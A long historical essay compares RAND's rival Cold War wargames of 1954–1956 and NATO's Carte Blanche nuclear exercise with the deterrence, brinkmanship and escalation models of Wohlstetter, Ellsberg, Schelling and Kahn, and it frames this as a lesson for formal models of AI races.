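# Cold War wargames that contradicted nuclear strategy models, and what they suggest for models of AI races

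## What the nuclear strategy models claimed and how a wargame can test them

From the 1950s to the 1980s, American officials, officers and civilian analysts played wargames about crises with the Soviet Union and about nuclear war. A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which people make the decisions and those decisions change what happens next. In the same decades, a fairly small circle of strategists wrote about how such a crisis ought to go, including what would deter an attack, how far a government could push a threat, and whether a nuclear war could stop once it had begun. Many of them worked at RAND, a California research corporation that worked largely for the US Air Force. The players often acted differently from what the strategists had described. Players in the early 1960s rarely escalated, and players in 1983 destroyed much of Europe in the simulation.

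The strategists' ideas that people tend to call "models" include three different things: formal models, verbal theories and doctrine. A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions about actors, options and payoffs, from which behaviour follows by mathematics or computation. A verbal strategic theory is an argument in prose, usually without an exact account of what each side wants or how badly. Doctrine is an official statement of how a government means to use its forces, and it often rests on a theory of how the enemy will respond. Most of the Cold War games contradicted verbal theories or doctrine, and they seldom involved formal models. This matters for using games to correct AI race models, because those models are formal. They describe companies or states competing to develop powerful AI, usually trading speed against safety.

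### Deterrence as a comparison of payoffs

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depended on which weapons would survive a surprise attack, whereas most commentators in the late 1950s thought it followed automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber alone at its own base, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

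So a force must be able to strike second to deter. It has to operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Wohlstetter also complained that some analysts assumed Soviet planners would attack in whatever way suited the West, over the Arctic and with plenty of warning. A wargame with a live opponent is one way to correct that assumption.

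Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned part of Wohlstetter's argument into a formal model. Each superpower can Strike, meaning an all-out nuclear attack, or Wait. For the Soviet side, let N be the value of no all-out war, F the value of striking first, S the value of being struck first, and q the chance, in Soviet eyes, that the Americans will strike. Waiting is worth (1 − q)N + qS, and striking is worth F. Soviet leaders therefore prefer to wait as long as

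q < (N − F) / (N − S)

Ellsberg called the quantity on the right the "critical risk". With invented values of 0 for N, −20 for F and −100 for S, the critical risk is 20 percent, and an ambiguous radar warning might raise the Soviet estimate of the chance of an American attack above that. If the United States then moves its missiles onto submarines, where a first strike cannot destroy them, F might fall to −80, which would raise the critical risk to 80 percent.

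The model also shows that adding weapons can weaken deterrence, which a count of weapons would miss. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put unprotected intermediate-range missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, since a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike far worse for the Soviet Union. If F falls to −21 and S falls to −150, the critical risk falls from 20 to 14 percent, so deterrence is weaker. Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined a worse possibility, that q itself might rise because each side fears what the other side fears, even when both calculate correctly.

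Ellsberg had limited confidence in the calculation because American estimates of Soviet values might be wrong, the values might shift during a crisis, or a subordinate might act without authority. He said of the whole framework that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions".

### The contest in risk-taking

Most crises were about something smaller than survival, such as the status of Berlin. In these crises, a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately was hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. Schelling proposed threatening a chance of war instead. A government takes steps that might get out of hand, and its opponent must decide how much of that danger to accept. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, defines this strategy, called brinkmanship, as "a deliberate and controlled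 loss of control".

Suppose a challenger gains 10 if the rival yields, loses 100 in a disaster, and gets 0 by backing down. If p is the chance of disaster, pressing on is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is above zero only while p is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. Suppose also that the rival loses 20 by yielding, 100 in a disaster, and nothing if the challenger backs down. The rival will then stand firm until the risk reaches 20 percent. As the risk rises, the challenger reaches its limit first and should back down. The outcome depends on whose limit is higher and on what each side can make the other believe about those limits.

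This calculation makes four assumptions. The first is that each side can only press on or back down, so nobody can propose a trade. The second is that the rival's values are known. If the rival would lose 5 by yielding, not 20, its limit is 5 percent and it should give way instead, but nobody can tell from the calculation which figure is right. The third is that the challenger can measure the risk and stop raising it at 8 percent. The fourth is that each side is a single decision-maker, with no general or ally who has a different limit. On the second assumption, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, draws the strong conclusion that successful blackmail is an art and lies outside logic, because payoffs and risks exist only in the minds of the people concerned.

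Later theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), a defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight. Once fighting starts, a nuclear exchange can happen by accident, and it becomes more likely the longer the fighting lasts. This danger can force the defender to buy more conventional forces, because it makes the defender less willing to fight. But the model still has only two players, both know each other's payoffs, and neither makes any decisions after fighting starts. A wargame can put people in that situation and record what they choose to do next.

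### The escalation ladder and limited nuclear use

Herman Kahn, who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, gave the most famous account of what might happen after the first shot. On an escalation ladder, conflict rises through ordered steps of violence, and each side can choose to stop at each step. Kahn's version, in his 1965 book *On Escalation*, had 44 rungs and six thresholds. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the bottom rung was an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top was "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. The first nuclear use came at rung 15. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect magazine, counted almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after that.

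In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder a "methodological device", a list of options, and insists that no path up it is inevitable. A chapter of his book, reissued by Routledge as Kahn (2010), deals with the metaphor's defects. But the metaphor still implies a claim about behaviour, that leaders will see the rungs and will be held back from the next one mostly by fear that the other side will overreact. Graduated pressure, the policy of raising force in steps until the enemy expects worse and gives in, depends on much the same claim.

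Limited nuclear use means firing a small number of nuclear weapons in the expectation that the war will stop short of general nuclear war. Kahn thought this expectation was reasonable if both sides had reliable command systems and understood controlled response, because governments would probably become extraordinarily cautious after a nuclear exchange. But he also wrote that no other line in war is as clear as the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them, and that two or three uses would wear it away.

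Defenders of the "firebreak" theory therefore wanted large conventional forces, so that the West could fight hard without using nuclear weapons. Bernard Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, objected that they were relying on a mechanical distinction and neglecting what the enemy intended, and that letting conventional violence mount was also risky. The two camps disagreed about whether frightened people who had crossed the clearest line available, the one between conventional and nuclear war, would recognise another place to stop.

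Opinion on how to respond to a nuclear attack could change quickly. In 1965, when Kahn asked audiences what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York, the overwhelming majority said he should call Moscow on the hot line. According to Kahn, five years earlier most would have chosen a massive response without any further communication. If he was right, the same game could have ended differently in 1960 and 1965 with no change in weapons or rules.

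### What there is to contradict

Some of these ideas are easier to test than others. Formal models are the easiest because their assumptions are written down, though it can still be hard to tell which assumption caused a failure. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, treated the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, and concluded that the United States should attack at once. No such war came. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, blames the assumption that players are rational and care only about themselves. Ellsberg's payoffs suggest that the model may also have misjudged what each side wanted, since the standoff is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if both sides prefer a successful first strike to peace.

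A verbal theory is harder to refute. If players jump from a border clash to a massive strike, a defender of Kahn's escalation ladder can say that Kahn never claimed they would climb one rung at a time. But the jump does contradict a looser belief, common among people who used the ladder, that there would be time and reason to pause on the way up.

Doctrine, unlike theory, commits a government to something, often for reasons that have little to do with theory. In the 1960s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, Air Force commanders asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to know what the upper limit should be. His staff made some arbitrary assumptions and settled on a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population. Those figures rested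 on a prediction that Soviet leaders facing such losses would not attack. Nobody had derived that prediction from anything, but a game can test it by having people play the Soviet leaders and seeing whether they attack.

### How a wargame runs

Schelling, who later ran crisis games, wrote in a passage quoted by Field that part of the study of games which mix conflict with common interest is "necessarily empirical". An analyst cannot work out alone what two parties will come to expect of each other. Nobody had fought a nuclear war in which both sides had the weapons, so there was little history to consult. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, saw games as a way to test a strategy before real events tested it.

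The usual format had two teams and a set of umpires. Blue played the United States or NATO, Red played the Soviet side, and Control ran the game and played everyone else. Jones (1985) describes the routine in *On Free-Form Gaming*, drawing on some thirty years of such games. Control writes a scenario, typically set six months to two years ahead, and a fact book on the forces available. Blue and Red sit in separate rooms, ideally with four to fifteen people in each, and argue about what to do while the game clock is stopped. Each team then writes out its orders, its messages to other governments, and any instructions that depend on what happens next.

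Control collects both sets of papers, decides what happens as a result, moves the clock forward and writes a new situation. Blue and Red get different versions, each containing only what that side would plausibly know. A game normally has three or four rounds. In each round, the teams have three to four hours, and Control then has the same amount of time. Afterwards everyone meets to review the game.

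In free-form games like this one, players may propose any move, and human umpires, called Control, judge its effect. Jones advised Control not to settle uncertainties by chance, but to choose outcomes that were plausible and served the purpose of the study, even if they were not the most likely. That gives Control a great deal of power over the story. When a war spreads, the attack is evidence about how players choose only if Red ordered it, not if Control announced that a local commander had made it.

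In a rigid game, fixed rules determine which moves are allowed and what effects they have, so two groups can play under identical conditions. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) reports that critics called free-form games unscientific because no one could replicate them, but it also notes that players in a rigid game normally cannot choose an alternative that its designer did not include. That limit is a serious problem when testing a theory, because the designer may well share the theorist's blind spots. Many games combine the two approaches, with rules for combat and umpires for politics.

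A military exercise differs from a wargame, although reports often mix the two. It puts real troops or headquarters staffs through a task, mostly to train them or to try out a plan, and it may follow a script. A NATO handbook lists three elements of a wargame: players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. If an exercise has the nuclear release order arrive at noon on the third day whatever the participants have done, they don't make the most important decision. The exercise can still show what the weapons would do to the ground under them and whether the staff could keep up.

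### The kinds of gap

A gap is a point where play departs from a model because a prediction fails, a value is wrong, or an option, actor or process is missing. Dixit and colleagues describe a real crisis in enough detail to illustrate most of these kinds of gap, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

A failed prediction is the easiest failure to notice but the least informative. If the challenger in the worked example presses on at a 15 percent risk of disaster, the model's prediction has failed, but the player may have valued the prize at 20 or misjudged the danger. Even officials in the same government can value an outcome differently. The American military chiefs believed that the missiles in Cuba had changed the balance of power substantially, while McNamara believed they had changed it "not at all", so a modeller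 who wanted the American payoff would have had to choose between their views.

People under pressure invent options that a model may leave out. In the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers seriously discussed only a strike on the missile sites, a wider air strike and an invasion. McNamara suggested a blockade late on the first day, but the group took most of the week to accept it, and Kennedy announced it on 22 October. A model built from the early list would have lacked the move that the United States actually made. A model can leave out actors just as easily. Cuban anti-aircraft crews fired on low-flying American aircraft at the height of the crisis, and a two-player model would not include them.

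The last kind of gap is a missing process, such as the misreading of signals. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a conciliatory private letter and soon afterwards a stiffer public one. Kennedy's advisers decided that hard-liners had forced the second letter on him, or even that he was no longer in charge. In fact the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both. Games probably understate this kind of misreading. Jones pointed out that Control cannot supply all the stray messages and noise that reach a real government, and that the teams could not cope with them if it did. Blue and Red therefore usually get clearer signals from each other than Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

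## Two rival Cold War games at RAND, 1954–1956

In the mid-1950s, a group of mathematicians and a group of social scientists at RAND each built a wargame about the whole of the Cold War, including trade and alliances as well as armies. Both groups called theirs the Cold War Game, or COW. The mathematicians made a rigid game, run by fixed rules. The social scientists thought this design ridiculous and made a free-form game, run by referees. The United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs in the mathematicians' game, but nobody ever used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' version.

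Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructed both games from RAND's archives. Emery argues that the outcomes differed because the social scientists' game, unlike the mathematicians', was realistic enough to make players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the games differed in so many ways that several more mundane explanations fit the record about as well.

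### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood did most of the design. Mood argued in a 1954 paper that recent mathematics had made gaming a way to solve problems previously left to expert judgement. With fixed rules, analysts could run the same game again under a different American strategy and compare the results. Helmer wanted the American player to follow a prescribed strategy while the other players imitated the reactions of other countries. The outcome would then predict the strategy's real-world results.

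Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, thought that realism and repeatability conflicted, because a realistic game soon overwhelmed its players and a game that was easy to repeat left out too much. Helmer admitted at a planning meeting in May 1954 that nobody was very good at prediction in political science.

The full version took two weeks to play in RAND's systems research laboratory. It had nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. The designers first considered giving each player a country, but decided to have each represent a "power focus" and have the players manage the nineteen countries jointly. Players could shift resources, trade, negotiate alliances and try to gain control of other countries. They could use underground organisations to sabotage an army, start strikes or overthrow a government. They could also acquire foreign bases, deploy forces in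 peacetime, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. They tracked all this with chips and pegs on boards in the open, so that everyone could see as much of a rival's position as the room allowed.

Helmer described the human player as "something like an analogue computer". The player took the place of a black box, receiving stimuli from the artificial environment and producing strategic decisions. Political experts could help to set up the model or supply data for it, but Helmer did not want anyone exercising intuitive judgement once play began. The game therefore depended on people at RAND responding to pegs on a board roughly as governments respond to events, and Helmer had no way to check that they did.

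Emery found two nuclear outcomes in the archive. According to committee minutes of 17 May 1954, the United States and the Soviet Union opened one play with hydrogen bombs, after which the third player, "a synthetic Middle East", occupied them both. The final round, which Helmer described in a memo of January 1955, started from what was then the present, ran for about two years of game time, and ended with the outbreak of atomic war. Emery calls the mathematicians quick to launch, which fits the play in the minutes much better than the final round. The players who opened with hydrogen bombs may only have been trying out the rules, whereas a war after two years of peace looks more like a crisis that went wrong.

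RAND recorded the whole two-week game but had no machine that could play the recordings when Emery did the research. We therefore don't know what the players said to each other as they went to war, and Emery had to infer their state of mind from their moves and the rules.

### What the loss table did to the price of a nuclear strike

The rules fixed in advance what a hydrogen-bomb attack would destroy. Emery reprints the table from a rule sheet of 1955:

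| Type of attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, and nobody hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The levels are not defined further there, though Level 3 presumably means a heavier attack. At every level, a quarter of the target's "effective population" went into emergency service the following year. If there was more than one attack in the same year, the rule was to "use maximum", so only the largest loss counted.

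A country with 100 units each of capital, population and military forces would have 50, 70 and 70 left after a Level 1 attack. Further Level 1 attacks in the same year would change nothing. If each attack instead destroyed half of the remaining capital, two attacks would leave 25 units and three would leave 12.5. Adding a Level 3 attack to a Level 1 attack destroys only the difference between the two rows, which is 10 more units of capital, 10 more of population and no military forces.

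So a country that had already suffered a full attack had little or nothing more to fear until the new year. This made retaliation credible, because the country could strike back without risking much further punishment. But keeping nuclear use limited depends on the fear of something worse, and the rule removed most of that fear for the rest of the year. A player who wanted to do more damage should have waited until January, when another attack, now at the Level 2 rate, would cut the target's capital from 50 units to 35. Players who studied the rules might plan around the calendar in this way, though no government would.

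The table also gave an advantage to whoever struck first, since a country that had already been hit that year could reply only at Level 2. Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk, the chance of enemy attack above which striking first is better, shows how much this mattered. Suppose both sides have ordinary attacks, each strikes once, and only capital counts. A player who strikes first loses 30 to the weakened reply, a player who waits while the rival strikes loses 50, and neither loses anything if there is peace. The critical risk is 30/50, so a player who cares only about their own losses should wait unless the chance of attack seems higher than 60 percent.

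The calculation changes for a player who wants to finish ahead of the rival. If the player strikes first, the rival loses 50 and the player loses 30, which is a lead of 20. Peace gives no lead, and waiting while the rival strikes leaves the player 20 behind, so striking first is better whatever the rival intends. Helmer described the game as a struggle for power, so its players may well have cared about who came out ahead. The calculation changes again if a third party stays out of the exchange and is undamaged. In 1954 the synthetic Middle East gained the most from the opening exchange, which a model of two superpowers cannot represent because it includes no third party.

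The table also assumed away Wohlstetter's problem of a disarming surprise attack, since even the heaviest attack left the victim with 70 percent of its military forces.

It is not certain which plays used these numbers. The minutes describing the opening exchange are some months older than the rule sheet, so the players in that exchange may have used a different table. The table does show the kind of choice the designers gave players. Hydrogen bombs carried a fixed, known and survivable penalty, and under some quite natural aims it was worth accepting.

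### Why the social scientists rejected the design

Hans Speier, a German exile who headed RAND's social science division, had worked on propaganda and occupation policy for the American government. Herbert Goldhamer had taken part in the armistice talks in Korea. Both had seen firsthand that calculations of power were only part of what moved officials, and perhaps not the largest part, according to *The Night Watchman* (Bessner 2013), a study of Speier's career. Speier thought game theory was useful, but called its insights "nonsense" when analysts considered them without the history and institutions in which governments make decisions.

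Speier's colleague Paul Kecskemeti had a more exact objection, which he had already made in 1952 about quantified social science in general. However many numbers a study contains, somebody had to interpret the world to get them. For the loss table, for example, somebody at RAND decided that a hydrogen-bomb attack would destroy 50 percent of a country's capital and that a second one would destroy no more. Helmer had kept judgement out of the play by moving it into the rules, where the players could not argue with it.

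The only political scientist among the players in the mathematicians' game complained that it "did not allow for any real political action". Helmer conceded that this would be devastating if true, but replied that players had bargained, threatened, bribed, subverted governments and attacked each other from start to finish. The game therefore involved plenty of politics, if politics is a struggle for power. Helmer found the general complaint that the game was unrealistic somewhat beside the point, because he and his colleagues had never aimed for detailed realism or claimed to have achieved it.

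Helmer was right that a model does not fail just because it leaves things out. Five commodities may be enough to study how trade affects alliances, which was one of the questions he had in mind in May 1954. But he also hoped to use the game's outcome to predict the consequences of American strategy, and some details matter much more for that. Whether a strategy leads to nuclear war depends almost entirely on how much the players believe they would lose in one. A rule that makes the second hydrogen bomb free could therefore decide the result, while a crude model of the wheat harvest would do little harm.

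Some of the criticism came from people much closer to the game, the staff of the systems research laboratory. They disliked the open boards, which they thought turned the exercise into "just a game" and kept the referees from controlling who knew what. They also worried that players would become absorbed in handling chips and lose sight of long-range strategy. The quarrel was therefore about more than mathematical ability. *A fiction of long standing* (Dayé, 2016) similarly argues that quite different ideas of what counted as science existed side by side across Cold War social science, including at RAND.

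*Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a lecture at the US Army War College, gives a simpler account of these events. It says that RAND's experimenters dropped numerical values early on because they had concluded that a formal game with a formal payoff would oversimplify the world and confuse any assessment of strategy. The social scientists did reach that conclusion, but the mathematicians drew nearly the opposite lesson. Helmer wrote that the experience had raised hopes of building a systems model of international politics around a game with many players, and Mood expected fast computers to handle the complexity that the boards could not.

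### How the social scientists' game worked

Goldhamer proposed the alternative in a 1954 paper and developed it with Speier, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt. The players represented the leaders of particular governments and had to know something about them. Goldhamer and Speier reported that every player had spent time in the relevant country and was familiar with many members of its ruling groups.

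Andrew Marshall and Kecskemeti wrote the rules, which dealt almost entirely with procedure. A player wrote down a move, gave it a date, and listed who would find out about it. The referee could overrule that list, and could leak all of the move, part of it, or a false version to an opponent. The referee also decided whether the real government could have made the move under its own laws and political habits. The player could argue, but had to change or drop a move ruled infeasible. Other players then had a set period to respond. The referee chose who went next, could ask players why they wanted to pass, and could take the game back to an earlier move and try a different branch.

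Bessner writes that players had to justify every move in writing from their expert knowledge, and that this kept them from making outrageous decisions. The rules Emery reprints are a little looser. Players could give reasons for a move, but had to only if the referee asked. Under either version, a player who wanted to start a nuclear war would probably have had to explain why to a colleague who knew the country well.

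A separate team played "Nature", supplying events that no government controls, such as the death of a leader, a famine, a riot or a technical discovery. Goldhamer thought the game would otherwise reduce the world to government decisions. Bloomfield adds that the Nature team caused trouble when play got slow. Together, the referees and the Nature team did the job that later games gave to Control.

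According to Emery, the Nature team's list of misfortunes left out nuclear accidents and launches that result from misperception. The mathematicians' game left them out too. Nuclear war could begin only if a team chose it, so neither game tested Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, which needs a risk of war that nobody chooses.

The teams also had different instructions. Red and the team for Western Europe had to act as they predicted their governments would. Blue could follow whatever strategy it thought best, without having to stick to the administration's policy or worry much about Congress and voters. Goldhamer and Speier gave Blue this freedom so that the game could test a wide range of American strategies. Blue's players therefore held back because they chose to, while Red's players held back because they predicted that Moscow would.

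### Four plays, and the caution of the bold

The social scientists played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two plays lasted a few days each and served mainly to work out the method. Eight people took part in the first, nearly all of them the game's designers and their close colleagues. The third ran for four weeks in the summer of 1955, and about a dozen RAND staff spent half their time on it. Real news kept interrupting the early plays, and a presidential statement or a Soviet announcement could upset what the players were doing, so the organisers set later plays in the near future.

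The fourth play lasted all of April 1956, and thirteen people worked on it almost full time, including three senior State Department officials. One of the officials, Jeffrey Kitchen, joined Goldsen and Hunt on the Blue team. Another, Edward Page, played Red with two of RAND's Soviet specialists, Raymond Garthoff and Robert Tucker. Harvey DeWeerd, Kecskemeti and Nathan Leites played Western Europe. Speier and Marshall refereed with Albert Franklin of the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's training school. A panel of economists and physicists stood by to answer technical questions. It included Herman Kahn, who published his escalation ladder nine years later.

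Red acted friendly and avoided openly aggressive moves, while continuing to modernise its armed forces and pressing forward on economic, cultural and political fronts. This caused Blue a good deal of trouble. The European governments said they would not spend heavily on defence until someone convinced them that the weapons and tactics would still make sense in the future. The players worried about Soviet missiles and how hard it would be to defend Europe against them, and they became more aware of how many people an atomic war there would kill. Blue and its allies began to question the whole plan for fighting such a war. France changed its government and commitments so often that the Americans found dealing with it maddening, as real American diplomats did.

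These arguments led to a detailed analysis of the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons and delivery systems with its European allies. In an assessment written the following month, Goldsen rated this analysis as one of the most useful products of the game. During play, the alliance that existed to deter Red also began to break up even though Red threatened nobody, a possibility that a theory of deterrence would tend to miss.

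No side used nuclear weapons in any of the four plays. The best-known description of how the players behaved is an October 1958 summary of the experiments by W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist. He wrote that players quickly felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold, imaginative policies in print or in the classroom, and had criticised Western leaders for timidity, were usually just as cautious once they had to decide. After the game, they tended to judge real foreign policy decisions differently.

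This claim bears directly on the theories the strategists were writing, because a model that takes its assumptions about behaviour from their articles will be wrong if they act differently in a role. But the evidence for it is thin. Davison's passage gives no names, no count of the players who changed, and no measure of their views before and after. Davison wrote it more than two years after the last play, and does not appear in Emery's lists of participants for the first and fourth plays. The passage is also about caution in general, so a player who declined to provoke a quarrel over Germany would count as having become cautious even if they had never considered using a nuclear weapon.

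### Did realism produce the restraint?

Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions, which led them to make moral judgements. The argument draws on Aristotle, who held that good decisions depend on weighing particular circumstances and can't be deduced from rules, and on David Hume, who held that moral judgement needs sympathy with other people. The social scientists asked players to weigh circumstances, whereas the mathematicians gave them percentages. According to Emery, players who saw only percentages had nothing to make them feel for the people who would die, and they used hydrogen bombs casually.

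There is decent evidence for the first half of this argument. Davison mentions the sense of responsibility, and Goldhamer and Speier wrote that players gained a new insight into the moral and intellectual difficulty of making foreign policy, which they credited partly to how seriously people took their roles. The second half is harder to support. Emery found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game, and suggests this is because moral language sounded unprofessional at RAND. That is plausible, since people often keep such thoughts to themselves, but the records would look the same if the players had no moral thoughts at all.

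One of Emery's own stories suggests the opposite. Jim Lipp, a RAND analyst, calculated that hydrogen bombs in Europe would kill nearly two million people even in the best case. The result almost made him vomit, and he asked to leave the project. He was reacting to a calculation, with no role to play and no realistic scenario. Numbers can evidently horrify people if they count deaths. In the mathematicians' game, population loss was one of three columns, and it affected play mostly as a loss of labour.

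Emery considers self-interest as an alternative explanation for the restraint and grants that it is "equally, if not more, plausible", but doubts it because fear of retaliation, if it were enough, should have held the mathematicians back too. However, self-interest depends on what a player stands to lose, and players in the two games faced very different losses. In the social scientists' game, a nuclear war would have had whatever consequences the experts in the room thought likely. In the mathematicians' game, if the table was in force, a country could lose at most 60 percent of its capital in a year, and a player who wanted to finish ahead of a single rival did best by striking first. Purely selfish players could therefore have started a nuclear war under the mathematicians' rules and avoided one under the social scientists' rules, even if they felt the same amount of emotion in both games.

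The scenarios may matter even more, because Red's policy in the fourth play never gave anyone a reason to consider nuclear weapons. Bloomfield observed that a game about a place such as Berlin could end in five minutes if one side had no real choice but to commit its strategic forces, although he had also seen such a crisis pass without fighting. Four weeks of argument about French politics and NATO budgets were much less likely to force such a choice. Emery does not report any moment when a team in the social scientists' game had to choose between using a nuclear weapon and accepting a serious defeat. If no team faced that choice, the absence of nuclear war in the game shows little about what players would have done if they had.

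The procedure also made a sudden attack less likely. A referee could reject a move that did not fit a government's past behaviour, and a surprise hydrogen-bomb attack would hardly have fitted any government's record. Emery describes no similar check in the mathematicians' game, where players could make any move on the list, including atomic war.

The two games also differed in their players and in what those players thought they were doing. Diplomats and regional specialists filled the teams in April 1956, and they may have been more careful than RAND's mathematicians in any game. Their exercise was also meant to teach. Bessner writes that Speier and Goldhamer hoped it would help analysts give advice that served American objectives while avoiding nuclear war. He also says they took much of their approach, perhaps without realising it, from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had wanted to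 train democratic politicians by putting students through something like real political argument. Players who know that the organisers want them to learn prudence may well act prudently. The mathematicians were trying out an experimental game, and may have pushed it to extremes to see how it worked.

Emery is not certain why the mathematicians' game went nuclear, and lists several possible reasons, including that the players never took it seriously or were deliberately testing its limits. That caution seems right. Two recorded nuclear outcomes in that game and four plays of its rival, two of them brief trials, are too few to separate the effect of realism from the effects of the losses, the scenario, the referees and the players. Emery nevertheless calls the comparison a strong test because the games took place at about the same time and in the same building. A strong test would have kept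 the players and the scenario the same and changed one thing, such as whether a second hydrogen bomb did any further damage.

RAND's social scientists did not run such a test. Their colleagues decided the game took too many people away from other work. The method moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then to the Pentagon, where the organisers wrote crises into the scenarios.

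## Exercises with battlefield nuclear weapons, 1955–1962

While RAND's analysts were playing their Cold War games, NATO's air forces and the US Army rehearsed nuclear war with real aircraft and troops and simulated bombs. Because these were military exercises, the participants did not decide whether the war would go nuclear. But the organisers estimated what the bombs would destroy, and their estimates strongly contradicted the idea that small nuclear weapons would let NATO defend Europe without ruining it.

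### The case for small nuclear weapons

NATO had far fewer soldiers in Europe than the Soviet Union, and American officers hoped nuclear weapons could make up the difference. *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the paratroop generals who led the US Army in the 1950s, describes an early version of the argument. In February 1952, after a study called Project VISTA, Pentagon analysts and scientists at the California Institute of Technology argued that battlefield atomic weapons would stop a Soviet invasion more effectively than strategic bombing.

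General James Gavin, who worked on VISTA, and like-minded officers expected NATO and Soviet leaders to agree tacitly to use only low-yield weapons, and only against military targets. Army units would spread out so that none was worth a bomb, then gather quickly to push through the gap that an American bomb had opened. The army's main field manual of 1954 described atomic munitions as "additional firepower of larger magnitude". The army also needed a nuclear role to protect its budget, because the air force and the navy had the long-range weapons that the Eisenhower administration favoured. "You had to show you could live with nuclear weapons," Gavin said years later, or go out of business.

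Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, made the best-known civilian case for preparing to fight a limited nuclear war in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He argued that if the United States could threaten only all-out war, Soviet leaders could take one small objective after another, none worth a world war. If it could also fight a limited nuclear war, it could make the Soviet losses from each attempt outweigh the gains. Kissinger thought both sides would respect the limits because both had an overwhelming interest in avoiding all-out war. But he described this restraint as psychological and not entirely stable, because a losing side would become more likely to threaten all-out war.

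The doctrine therefore predicted that Soviet leaders would observe the limits and that Western Europe would survive if they did. The 1955 exercises tested only the prediction about survival.

### Carte Blanche

NATO held Carte Blanche from 20 to 28 June 1955 over West Germany, the Low Countries and part of France. About 3,000 aircraft from seven countries took part, according to NCAP, a British archive of aerial photographs. One allied air force played the invader and another the defender, and they simulated nuclear attacks on airfields and troop concentrations. According to Trench Art's *A 1955 War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into the Nuclear Abyss*, umpires told the people at each air base when they had been bombed, how far away the bomb had landed and what damage it had done.

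Air Commodore Peter Wykeham-Barnes, a senior officer in NATO's air command, told the press afterwards that tactical nuclear war favoured the aggressor and that an all-out atomic war would have "no winners and no losers". The magazine Der Spiegel obtained more details through a leak. The two sides had used 335 simulated bombs, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and 268 of them had exploded in West Germany. Exercise officials estimated 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded.

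Other accounts give different totals. *The Airborne Mafia* puts the umpires' estimate at two million dead, excluding deaths from radiation, while NCAP gives 4.5 million civilian casualties from 300 bombs in two days. NCAP's figure presumably includes the wounded, which would put it close to the leaked total of 5.2 million dead and wounded. These are all estimates, and the method behind them is unclear, so the figure of 1.7 million is more reliable as a rough magnitude than as an exact count.

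The exercise's geography probably inflated the count of bombs on West Germany. NATO could not fly mock attacks over Soviet-held territory, so both sides had bases in NATO countries. Der Spiegel reported that 171 bombs were aimed at the defender and 164 at the attacker. Since 268 exploded on German soil, at least 97 must have been the defender's, and in a real war many of them would have fallen further east. But even if the true West German toll were half the official one, 850,000 people would have died there in about a week.

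West Germany was so crowded, and the bombs so numerous, that attacks on military targets were enough to kill millions of people without anyone deliberately bombing cities. The toll works out at about 6,300 dead for each bomb on German soil. That is a small fraction of the deaths at Hiroshima, and roughly what one would expect from attacks on airfields and troops. The doctrine called for limiting attacks to such targets.

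Wykeham-Barnes's remark about the aggressor raises a separate problem for the doctrine that nuclear weapons would help an outnumbered defender. Aircraft at a known airfield are easy to destroy on the ground, which gives a large advantage to the side that strikes first. In Ellsberg's model, that advantage lowers the critical risk, so battlefield weapons that depended on airfields could make both sides quicker to strike in a crisis.

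### How West Germany reacted

The exercise came at an awkward time for the West German government, which was asking parliament to approve a new army. According to Der Spiegel, the government had urged NATO not to release any details. NATO's report on its 1955 exercises twice noted the extreme political implications of Carte Blanche and advised care in public relations.

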